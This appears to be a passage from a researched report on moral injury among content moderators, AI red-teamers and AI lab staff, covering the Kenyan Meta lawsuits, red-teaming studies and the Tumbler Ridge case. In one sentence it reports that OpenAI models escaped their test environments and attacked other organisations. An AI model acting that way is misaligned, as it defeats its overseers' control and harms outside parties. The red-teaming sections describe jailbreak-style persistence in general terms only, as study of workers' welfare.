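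About 185 other moderators sued in 2023, after Meta decided to close the Nairobi hub. They allege that the companies dismissed them unlawfully and that Meta told its next contractor not to hire them. The court has since combined the two older cases, which now include allegations of forced labour, human trafficking and harm to mental health. Meta argues that it never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts have no authority over it. Sama says it always followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services, according to The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

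The main medical evidence reached the court on 4 December 2024. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and classed 81% as having severe PTSD. Their reported symptoms included nightmares, flashbacks and paranoia, and one woman developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing maggots in a decomposing hand. Odongo reports that symptoms lasted at least a year after people left the job, and that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. Kanyanya concluded that the moderation work was the main cause.

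This is serious evidence that many of the claimants are ill. Even if all 41 of those he did not assess were well, about 63% of the whole group would still have severe PTSD. But the figure is not a rate for moderators in general, because claimants volunteered for assessment in a case about their own injuries, and people who felt well had less reason to join. They had also lost their jobs, and many had lost their work permits, which could have added to their distress. Malgwi points out that many African moderators come from places with histories of conflict, so some may have had earlier trauma. All this makes the cause harder to establish, but it doesn't show that the diagnoses are wrong.

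The court has not yet tested Kanyanya's conclusion at trial. Judges have mainly considered who can be sued and where. In June 2023, interim orders required Meta to provide psychiatric care, and a judge treated the company as the moderators' "true employer". Settlement talks failed that autumn, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals, allowing both cases to go to trial.

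On 22 April 2026 the employment court ordered a Meta director and several other people who had given sworn statements to appear for cross-examination. It also refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended claim. The parties were then still waiting for a hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The dispute was still open on 17 November, when Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reported that the human rights group The Oversight Lab was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. No ruling so far settles whether the work made anyone ill, and none concerns moral injury.

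### Does moral injury recur in trust and safety work?

In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) call moral injury "not an aberration but a recurring condition" in trust and safety. This is the industry's name for the work of protecting users, and it includes moderators and the staff who write and manage a platform's rules.

Skeadas and colleagues compare platform staff with military veterans. Both kinds of work attract people who want to protect others, and both groups suffer from grief and burnout. These symptoms can be signs of moral injury in veterans, so Skeadas and colleagues infer that they probably are in platform staff too. They say the injury could arise when staff see harm that the company could reduce, but the company decides that other things matter more. It could also arise when staff win promotions for work that troubles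 their conscience, or lose their jobs and expect the protections they built to weaken. The problem is worst, they argue, for moderators and data labellers, who have to go along with decisions they disagree with to keep their jobs.

These symptoms are weak evidence of moral injury. Burnout has many causes, and treating it as a sign of moral injury would include almost any exhausted workforce. Skeadas and colleagues also write that at least 50% of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, but Maguen and colleagues found a rate of 6.5% in their national sample. The 50% figure is much closer to the share of veterans who report a potentially morally injurious event. Skeadas and colleagues present no measurements from trust and safety staff, and they ask for more research. They also accept that people closer to violence may have stronger symptoms.

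The description of how injury could arise is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on veterans. An executive who knowingly leaves users exposed to a serious danger could commit a betrayal in Shay's sense. Hospitals and animal shelters are also closer comparisons than combat, since their staff work under managers, targets and shortages. It's therefore plausible that potentially morally injurious events recur in trust and safety, although Skeadas and colleagues have not shown that the injuries themselves recur.

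### How much of the distress is moral injury?

Nobody measured moral injury in these surveys and medical reports, so the distress they record is not established moral injury. Zhang and colleagues found moral injury themes in interviews with AI content workers, but those themes don't show how common it is. The Kenyan diagnoses don't show this either, because many people with PTSD may have no moral injury.

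The evidence for secondary traumatic stress is much stronger. Reviewers describe intrusive images, nightmares and fear for their families, and moderators exposed daily report more secondary trauma than those exposed less often. It is probably the best single explanation for distress among the most heavily exposed reviewers, including many of the Kenyan claimants, who were diagnosed with PTSD, a condition with much the same symptoms.

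Exposure to distressing material may not fully explain moderators' distress. The average CORE-10 score in the 2025 replication was 10.7. From that average and the differences between groups, we can estimate that moderators with daily exposure averaged roughly 14 and everyone else a little over 9. Spence and DeMarco cite a general population average of 4.7, so even moderators without daily exposure scored about twice as high as the public. The comparison is rough, because these were mostly young workers in Asia and the public sample may have been quite different. Still, something other than frequent shocking material may be hurting them. It could be moral conflict, but it could as easily be time pressure, monotony or insecure work.

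Moral injury is therefore likely to account for a smaller share than secondary traumatic stress, but there is no existing figure for how much smaller. A fairly simple study could help, in which researchers give the MIOS and a measure of secondary trauma to two teams that review equally graphic material. Only one team would be able to alert the police and find out what happened to the victim. If the teams had similar nightmares but the team that couldn't do this had more shame or loss of trust, moral conflict would be the likely reason for the difference.

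## Red-teaming and the deliberate production of harmful output

Content reviewers judge harmful material that already exists, while red-teamers have to get an AI system to produce it by working out what a malicious person would want and then asking for it. This active role is the main reason to expect shame-related injury in red-teamers, but the direct evidence comes from very few people.

### How a session works

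Suppose Maya tests a chatbot before its release, and today she has to find out whether it would help a violent man trace his ex-wife, who is hiding from him. She reads forum posts by such men to learn how they talk and justify themselves. Then she writes to the chatbot as if she were one of them. It refuses, so she changes her story and tries again. On the ninth attempt it gives her a workable plan. She copies the plan into a report, rates how harmful it is, records what worked and starts on the next case.

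*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the source of the phrase "antagonistic imagination", describes much the same cycle. It adds that red-teamers may pose as vulnerable users as well as villains, for example as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

The ex-wife in Maya's session does not exist, and the company can now fix the fault. Maya was doing her job and it made the product safer, an external explanation that should protect her from shame. But the plan was good, and she may wonder why it came to her so easily. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A red-teamer who believes this will see skill at the job as evidence of bad character.

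### What red-teamers have reported

The main evidence that red-teamers think this way comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at the task. This finding was a theme, not a scale score, and the paper does not report how many people described it. Only nine of the 67 survey respondents and seven of the 22 interviewees did any red-teaming, and of these, just four respondents and one interviewee did only red-teaming. The others also labelled data or moderated content, which could have caused some of their distress.

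One interviewee described diving into white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then bringing it back to the team. The same person had to generate, test and sort sexual content, child endangerment content, violence and racism. Another interviewee liked working from a prepared list of prompts because of the reassurance that "I didn't come up with this". The model's replies would be just as ugly whoever wrote the prompts, so the list mainly relieved this person of authorship. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that the discomfort was moral and not only a reaction to the material.

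The survey figures are less alarming than the interviews. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. People who spent more hours a week on the content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). But these figures pool all 67 respondents, only nine of whom were red-teamers. The red-teamers had less exposure than most of the others, so on that basis they should have slept better, though the published results don't show whether they did. Two respondents kept revisiting past choices and felt guilty outside work hours, but the paper does not give their roles.

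Zhang and colleagues then held two workshops with 14 content workers, who voted on whether eleven problems from the first phase matched their experience. Psychological and physical symptoms were among the problems that drew the most agreement, and moral injury was among the three that drew the least. This is some evidence against the idea that moral injury is common in content work generally, but it is weak evidence about red-teamers, because only one participant, a volunteer, identified as an AI tester. Zhang and colleagues called for research comparing moral injury in people who generate harmful material with people who only view it, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

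### Actors, soldiers and virtual victims

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Sachin Pendse and colleagues, makes the fullest case that red-teaming carries its own risk. They use the term "interactional labor" for the repeated cycle of playing a malicious person, anticipating harms and documenting them. They argue that helping to create distressing material can hurt people in ways that watching it does not. Because there is little direct evidence, the argument relies heavily on comparisons with other kinds of work.

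Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees developed similar symptoms, and others mistook a character's thoughts for their own. Red-teamers also take on someone else's point of view, sometimes after a lot of research. But an actor uses body and voice and may live with one role for weeks, whereas Maya types for an hour and a half and may play several people in that time. The harm is also different, because an actor who can't shake off a character has a blurred sense of self, which need not involve guilt. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teamers with undercover police, who sometimes suffer a "loss of self" after regularly breaking rules for a good cause, but that harm need not involve guilt either.

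The comparison with veterans is closer to moral injury. Several studies found more PTSD symptoms in American veterans who had killed than in those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. A study of red-teamers would also need to separate the effects of doing something harmful from the effects of seeing it. But the veterans' acts had real victims, as do those of slaughterhouse workers, whom Pendse and colleagues also cite. Studies of these groups therefore can't show what happens to someone who causes only imaginary harm.

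Pendse and colleagues try to fill that gap with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment. Participants had to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she was not real, but they still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. When she communicated only by text, the physical signs were weaker but still above baseline.

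This is the best of the analogies because it shows that people can be upset by hurting something unreal. But stress during an experiment is very different from lasting guilt. Much red-teaming uses text, the condition with the weaker effect, although six of the nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey also worked with images. The virtual woman was also a victim, whereas Maya's chatbot is more like an accomplice, because Maya persuades it to help her harm a third person who never appears.

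Pendse and colleagues sometimes overstate the evidence. They attribute nightmares, poor sleep and hypervigilance to red-teamers based partly on Zhang and colleagues' findings about content workers in general. They also write that 93.1% of moderators in one survey had moderate to severe distress, when the figure was 34.6%. Their first-hand testimony comes from Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* that their red-teaming took "a deep emotional toll". Selinger and Leong were describing a gruesome image that they expected to remember for far too long, which sounds more like shock than moral conflict. The paper is also not fully independent of the AURA study, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of both.

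### The crowdworkers who enjoyed it

An early study at the AI company Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), gives a much happier picture. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers to make chatbots say offensive and harmful things. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. In each, they held a short conversation, chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn and rated their own success. Ganguli and colleagues report that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

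However, the published well-being scores come from a follow-up task in which workers read and rated finished conversations, which is content review rather than attacking a model. Fifteen people returned 49 questionnaires, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.24 for ashamed and 0.31 for upset, compared with 0.92 for inspired and 1.73 for attentive. Bad feelings were therefore rare and good ones fairly mild. For the attack task, the paper mentions surveys and informal feedback but gives no scores. Pendse and colleagues treat the measures as evidence about red-teamers, although they mostly describe reviewers.

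Selection probably explains some of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' interviews. The reviewers received the questionnaire after ten tasks, or about 100 conversations, so anyone who hated the work could have already left. Answering was optional, and the questionnaire was sent through a chat channel the reviewers shared with the research staff. The replies were anonymous, but people who liked the project were probably more willing to respond.

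Task length explains less than one might expect. Each conversation was short, usually one to four turns, but about 50 people carried out some 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so the busiest group may have averaged up to 60 hours per person. Pay explains even less. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which put them at or a little above California's minimum wage, while the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed were mostly full-time employees and probably earned more. Piecework may have made the task less absorbing, though, because some crowdworkers collected insults in bulk by reusing a single template, which takes very little imagination.

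Freedom to choose topics seems more important. Anthropic let its crowdworkers pick their own and encouraged them to stay within their personal tolerance for risk. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common subjects, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation came up less often. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' interviewee described having to generate child endangerment content. But this freedom can weaken oversight, because nobody tests the worst subjects if everyone avoids them.

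The chatbots of 2022 were also much weaker than current ones and, in this study, produced only text. A plan that makes no sense is easier to dismiss than one that would work.

### Attacking a model with stereotypes about oneself

A newer study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), measured 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities before and after they spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce demeaning stereotypes about people like them. Many employers and others in the country look down on this group. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

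Distress and negative mood rose sharply, with effect sizes of about 1 (researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large). Participants also became more conscious of stigma and had a lower opinion of their group's standing. Their personal self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. The researchers were worried enough by the reactions of five of the 20 participants to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 participants thought the session was too short, and many felt empowered by protecting others from biased AI.

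This is good evidence that a short session can upset people, even when they have volunteered and can stop at any time. It makes task length seem an even weaker explanation for the Anthropic results. Hourly pay was also similar, at $38 for a session of two hours or a little more. The more obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues assigned a personal topic. They also turned away seven applicants with possible trauma symptoms, so less carefully screened volunteers might have reacted more strongly.

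Kim and colleagues did not measure moral injury, and their results don't establish that writing the attacks caused the distress. Without a control group, they can't rule out that reading insults about one's own group would have been just as upsetting. The results also don't support the idea that success makes people feel worse. Mood worsened more in people who found the task frustrating, and self-esteem tended to fall in those who felt they had tried hardest, but the researchers report no link between distress and the number of successful attacks. They also took the second set of measurements straight after the task, when people might still have been upset by even a harmless argument.

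### Who does the work, and who can refuse

If being able to choose the work protects red-teamers, some are better protected than others. Gillespie and colleagues, in an essay rather than an empirical study, point out that salaried red-teamers have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment. Companies increasingly send the work to outside vendors, often overseas, whose staff have fewer protections. Volunteers can leave, but they depend on whatever support the organisers provide. More than 2,000 people took part in one public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. The organisers considered it safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, but some participants may have needed help and not asked for it.

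All nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five used it. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to seek support. Another said the well-being sessions were not for vendors.

Gillespie and colleagues also worry that companies will rely on minority employees to test for prejudice against their own groups. The Korean results suggest that this could harm those employees. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They conclude that marginalised workers bear a disproportionate share of the burden, although only two of their participants were women.

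Their interviews also show how an organisation can strengthen or weaken a red-teamer's belief that the work does some good, which is the best defence against shame. One participant found the job very meaningful because he was testing systems and not stealing information or breaking the law. Another, who worked for an outside contractor, had helped to produce fabricated news of weather disasters. Managers first thought the material might help promote the product, then became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. A red-teamer in his position has made something harmful and can no longer be sure that it will lead to a fix. Ren and colleagues do not report that he suffered moral injury.

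Better evidence will be hard to get. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, explains that companies often do this work in confidential settings where researchers can rarely observe it.

### What automation leaves for people

Software can now write attacks, send them to a model and score the replies. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks generally did better on tasks that needed systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on tasks that needed creativity. AI has improved a lot since then, so the human share of the work has probably shrunk.

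The effect of automation on Maya depends on which steps she keeps. If software writes the requests and she reads the results, her risk of shame should fall because she is no longer the author. But the software might make thousands of attempts a day, leaving her with much more to read. Her job would become content review, which carries a risk of secondary traumatic stress. If software also scores the replies, she will see only the cases it cannot settle.

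Pendse and colleagues expect those remaining cases to be more extreme than what red-teamers see now, because automated tools will miss material that is rare in their training data. That could happen, but rare material is not necessarily gruesome. A tool might catch every description of torture and miss a politely worded insult to graduates of regional universities. People would then review the subtle cases, which could be tiring to judge but less likely to cause nightmares.

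Gillespie and colleagues worry instead that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their support. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push for automation with what happened in content moderation, and argues that tools should support human judgement rather than replace it.

Workers have mostly wanted automated help. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees welcomed anything that would reduce their exposure. Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red-teamers on automation, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. These findings don't show whether automation has reduced anyone's exposure. A company could find out by recording how many hours its red-teamers spend on harmful output, and how severe that output is, before and after it introduces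 the tools. No company appears to have published such figures.

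## Being overruled on a safety judgement

Red-teamers and content reviewers find dangers, but other people usually decide what to do about them. A worker may therefore judge that something is dangerous, report it to someone who can act, and be overruled. She then goes back to work under the same rules, and months later she may learn what resulted from the decision.

These steps hurt in different ways. Losing the argument causes moral distress, because she thinks she knows the right action and can't take it. Staying in the job may make her feel like an accomplice. If she later learns that harm followed, the disagreement has become a failure to prevent it, and she may also conclude that her managers betrayed her. Many workers never reach that last step, because no harm follows or nobody tells them the result.

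### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, software at OpenAI flagged the account of a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and that some recommended contacting Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not contact them. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the user's activity did not meet the criteria for an imminent threat.

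On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After the ban, she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

Most of what the public knows about the internal debate comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report and from people suing the company. Summaries of the *Journal* report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the staff debated and decided against calling the police. Reviewers who wanted to call may feel betrayed if managers overruled them, but if the reviewers made the decision themselves,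 those who argued against calling may now feel worse.

OpenAI's rule for referring users to the police made this kind of conflict possible. The company's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may refer the case to the police. A reviewer could therefore believe that a user was very dangerous, but the case would not meet the rule if nothing suggested that an attack was close.

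In April 2026 the families of seven victims sued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards and improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. In a post on its safety policies, the company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk", which is firmer than saying it may do so. But a reviewer who fears a user and can't say when the attack will come would still have to argue that the risk is "imminent". The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps to address the community's concerns, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming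 Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

People who were at the school during the shooting filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

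OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that political and public relations concerns played no part. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether some staff wanted to call the police.

The litigation may settle some of this. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported on 18 September that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits. Three days later British Columbia filed its own suit, and Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On 3 December a judge ordered that the conversations be released on 8 December, with some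 redactions (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The release should help outsiders judge how alarming the chats were, but it probably won't reveal who decided not to call, or why.

No public evidence shows how any of this affected the reviewers. Kwon said his teams know they could face a choice on any working day that stays with them for life. That may well be true, but he was speaking about the work in general, as an executive defending his company during a lawsuit.

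### Moral residue and the crescendo effect

Nursing ethicists have a theory about how being overruled repeatedly affects people. They use the term moral residue for the feelings that remain after a morally distressing episode. In 2009 Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that this residue builds up over repeated episodes, which they called the crescendo effect. In their account, a nurse's distress rises while she has to continue a treatment she thinks is cruel. It falls when the case ends, but not all the way, so her distress starts higher in the next case.

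Suppose Ana, the chatbot reviewer, normally has a distress level of 1 out of 10. Her manager refuses to report a threatening user, and her distress rises to 6. A month later it settles at 2. If an equally serious case adds the same 5 points, she will reach 7 and then perhaps settle at 3. By the fifth case she may react very strongly to something that would once have only annoyed her, and her manager may think she is overreacting because he sees only the latest dispute.

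On some accounts, rising moral distress ends in numbness. *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners* describes a breaking point followed by "ethical stillness", in which people protect themselves by ceasing to feel moral distress. If this happened to Ana, she would seem to have recovered, but she would have stopped caring which users her manager reported.

The theory is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it. The paper on general practitioners describes the crescendo as "theorised", and *Predictors of Moral Distress Among Nurses* says only that accumulated residue "may result in" one. That study and *The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses* are both cross-sectional, so neither can show whether anyone's baseline rises over time. Researchers also don't agree on what the term means. In *Moral Distress, Health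 and Intention to Leave*, "crescendo" refers to distress that rises and then falls as the acute phase passes, which is the less controversial half of the theory.

Research on nurses offers some indirect support. *How Do Nursing Students Perceive Moral Distress?* cites research in which nurses who had cared for terminally ill patients for longer had more moral distress. Some of the emergency nurses in *When Ethics Hurts*, a review, described feeling hardened over time. But nurses with more experience also have more bad cases to remember, so they could report more distress even if each new case affects them no more than the first did. The most distressed nurses may also leave, so those who stay may be more resilient than nurses in general.

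A good test would measure the same people before and after several episodes and check whether their distress returns to the same level each time. *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* surveyed hospital workers repeatedly during the pandemic, but mainly to study the relationship in its title. Nobody appears to have run such a test on AI workers. If the theory is right, losing the argument in June 2025 could have affected an OpenAI reviewer even if the user had never hurt anyone.

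### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

The best-known person to go through this whole sequence was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. In July 1985 he warned in a memo that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail and cost lives. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with near-freezing weather forecast for the launch of the shuttle Challenger, he and his colleagues argued on a conference call that NASA should wait. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They approved the launch, and the next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

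Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the disaster that he had left the meeting feeling badly defeated, but that he had done all he could to stop the launch. He also said he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He objected that the engineers, who normally had to show that a launch was safe, had to prove that this one was unsafe.

A few weeks after the disaster, he told National Public Radio (NPR) that he was so torn up inside he could hardly talk about it. He later took extended sick leave and did not return to the job. Losing the argument may not have been the only cause of his distress. Colleagues shunned him after he testified, and such retaliation can also cause distress.

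He also differed from the OpenAI reviewers in knowing that his managers could have saved the crew, because the launch could not have gone ahead that morning if they had listened to him. A reviewer who wanted to call the police can't know whether a call would have prevented harm. Officers might have visited the user and taken her seriously, or they might have found nothing they could act on. This uncertainty might comfort a reviewer, but it could also leave them wondering for years.

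### Institutional betrayal and ordinary lost arguments

The psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd use the term institutional betrayal for harm that an organisation does to people who depend on it, including by failing to prevent wrongdoing or respond to it. In their 2013 study of 345 female university students, nearly half of those who had had an unwanted sexual experience reported that an institution had failed them in connection with it. Those women had more anxiety and dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) than the women who reported no such failure.

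The study was cross-sectional, and the people the institutions had failed were themselves victims, whereas an overruled reviewer is usually upset about harm to somebody else. But she does depend on her employer, because she can't act on her findings without its permission. If the company asks for her judgement of a threat and then ignores it for a bad reason, it seems fair to call that betrayal.

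Everyone who works in an organisation loses arguments, and most of these losses cause no moral injury. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a fairly ordinary case. After a study of heavy users, safety researchers at OpenAI had the idea of encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company dropped the idea, then returned to it months later, after reports of how severely ChatGPT had affected some users.

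That objection was about the quality of the evidence, so a researcher could lose the argument and still respect the people who won it. Executives in a second OpenAI case gave a worse reason. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, which didn't answer the claim that hurrying was dangerous. Some months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

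The company's motive matters even more. Suppose two companies each decline to report the same user, who later kills people. The first believes the evidence is too weak to justify sending police to someone's home, and the second is afraid of bad publicity. The outcome is the same, but only the second company has betrayed its reviewers in Jonathan Shay's sense. The dispute over Lehane's role could therefore matter to the reviewers as well as to the court. But a reviewer's distress will depend on what she believes the motive was, and if nobody tells her the real one, she may assume a worse one.

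Fair procedure probably offers some protection. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples of people reacting to decisions such as layoffs and pay, and found that unfavourable outcomes caused much less resentment when people thought the procedure was fair. Thiokol did badly by that standard, because its managers changed the burden of proof and then settled the question without the engineers. But the people in those studies had mostly lost money or a job, and a fair hearing may be much less comforting when children have died.

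Some AI workers never get a hearing for their concerns. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, but who had little authority to do it. Their companies put product launches first, their concerns were hard to express in the metrics that managers reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They often had to persuade colleagues one by one, at some risk to their careers. A concern may lapse there without anyone formally rejecting it, which leaves the worker with no decision to appeal against and no reasons to consider. The study did not measure moral injury, but moral distress is an obvious possibility.

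The stakes and the outcome also affect how hard it is to be overruled. Few people are haunted by losing an argument about a button, but if someone dies, a worker can relive even a fair and well-reasoned decision for years. Managers can't know the outcome when they decide, but they can explain their reasons honestly and listen properly. If the outcome is terrible, the worker is likely to go over whether they did.

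### The case for the people who said no

The reviewers who wanted to call the police and the people who disagreed with them both had serious arguments, though it is easy to sympathise with the reviewers because we know what happened.

Attackers are very rare, so even good reviewers will mostly report harmless people. If one of 10,000 users flagged for writing about shooting someone will really do it, reviewers who identify the attacker and clear 95% of the others will still report about 500 people who were writing fiction, venting or fantasising. Armed officers will go to some of these people's homes, and a few of them will be in a mental health crisis at the time. Other people will hear about it and stop telling a chatbot, or perhaps anyone, what they are thinking.

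Privacy is a real interest and also a convenient excuse for a company. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former worker called Sarah who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations.

Hindsight also makes the June decision look simpler than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known. The Challenger engineers' case also looks stronger now than it did that night. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern, and the seals had been damaged on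 a warm flight as well as a cold one.

Hindsight can distort the reviewers' own memories too. A reviewer who wanted to call the police may remember being surer than she was, and become angrier with her managers than is fair. One who thought the threshold had not been met may remember warning signs as obvious at the time, though they stood out only after February, and feel guilty for missing them. The released chats could make this worse if they include the second account, which the reviewers had never seen.

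These arguments justify having a threshold and show that a decent person could have voted against calling the police, but they don't establish that the decision was right. Several reviewers had read the flagged conversations, and some were worried enough to want the police involved. Their concern should count for a lot, though it is hard to say how much without knowing how often the same people had urged a call before and been wrong.

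### Is guilt fitting?

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel something that no bystander feels, not even a passenger in the cab. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Friends will be right to tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but we would think less of him if he cheerfully agreed and drove on.

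Unlike guilt, agent-regret doesn't require the person to have done wrong. It seems to fit a reviewer who read the conversations carefully, applied the rule honestly and concluded that the company should not call. She played a part in a decision that may have cost lives. If her judgement was reasonable, she has nothing to feel guilty about, but it would be strange if she felt only what someone who read about it in a newspaper would feel.

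A reviewer who pressed a safety judgement and was overruled is harder to classify. She is like a passenger who shouted at the driver to brake. She has reason to grieve, and to be angry if the person who overruled her was careless, but her decision didn't cause the harm. Guilt would be fitting only if she had held something back, for example by softening her report because she knew her manager didn't want to hear it.

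Almost nobody can be sure of having done everything. A reviewer could always have sent one more email, or broken the company's rules and called the police herself. But if every employee who lost an argument had a duty to call the police, the threshold would mean nothing, and the most frightened employee would make every decision. "All she could" has to mean all that someone in her job could reasonably do with what she knew.

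Such reasoning may not help much. Boisjoly's colleague Bob Ebeling had also argued against the launch, and thirty years later, aged 89, he told NPR that he still blamed himself and should have done more. Hundreds of listeners wrote to say that he had done his best. He was grateful, but he pointed out that none of them was from NASA or Thiokol. Then two people from the conference call contacted him. Allan McDonald was a Thiokol manager who had opposed the launch, and George Hardy was a NASA official who had challenged the engineers. Hardy told Ebeling not to torture himself. Ebeling said his mind was easier after that, and he died a few weeks later. There is no public record of anyone at OpenAI saying something similar to the reviewers who wanted to call the police.

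## Working on systems one believes to be dangerous

Some people at AI companies think the technology they work on every day could kill everyone. If they are right, their work may bring that harm closer even when it goes well. This is a harder problem than that of a reviewer whose manager overrules her, because she can still believe that her job is worth doing and that the company got one decision wrong.

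Suppose Owen designs safety tests for an AI company's newest models, and he thinks AI could well escape human control within ten years. His tests make the models safer, but they also help the company release them, and the revenue pays for more powerful models. Nobody has overruled him, so he has no particular decision to resent. The disaster he fears may never happen, and if it does, thousands of other people will have helped to cause it.

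### Can a risk injure someone before it comes true?

Under Jonathan Shay's definition, moral injury can occur long before any disaster, because it involves betrayal by leaders. If a chief executive promises not to train a stronger model until the current one passes a certain test, and then trains it anyway, the executive has betrayed the staff even if the new model never causes harm. But if the company was always frank about the danger and an employee joined knowing it, nobody has betrayed that employee.

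The 2009 definition by Litz and colleagues requires a transgression, so whether Owen's work qualifies depends on what he believes. If he thinks only that killing people is wrong, he has not yet violated his beliefs. If he also thinks it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without asking them, he may already be doing so. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has done wrong and may be ashamed the next morning, but he is much less likely to be haunted for years than a man who killed a child on the way. Working on a dangerous system could therefore count as a potentially morally injurious event, though probably a weaker one than causing a death. Nobody seems to have tested this.

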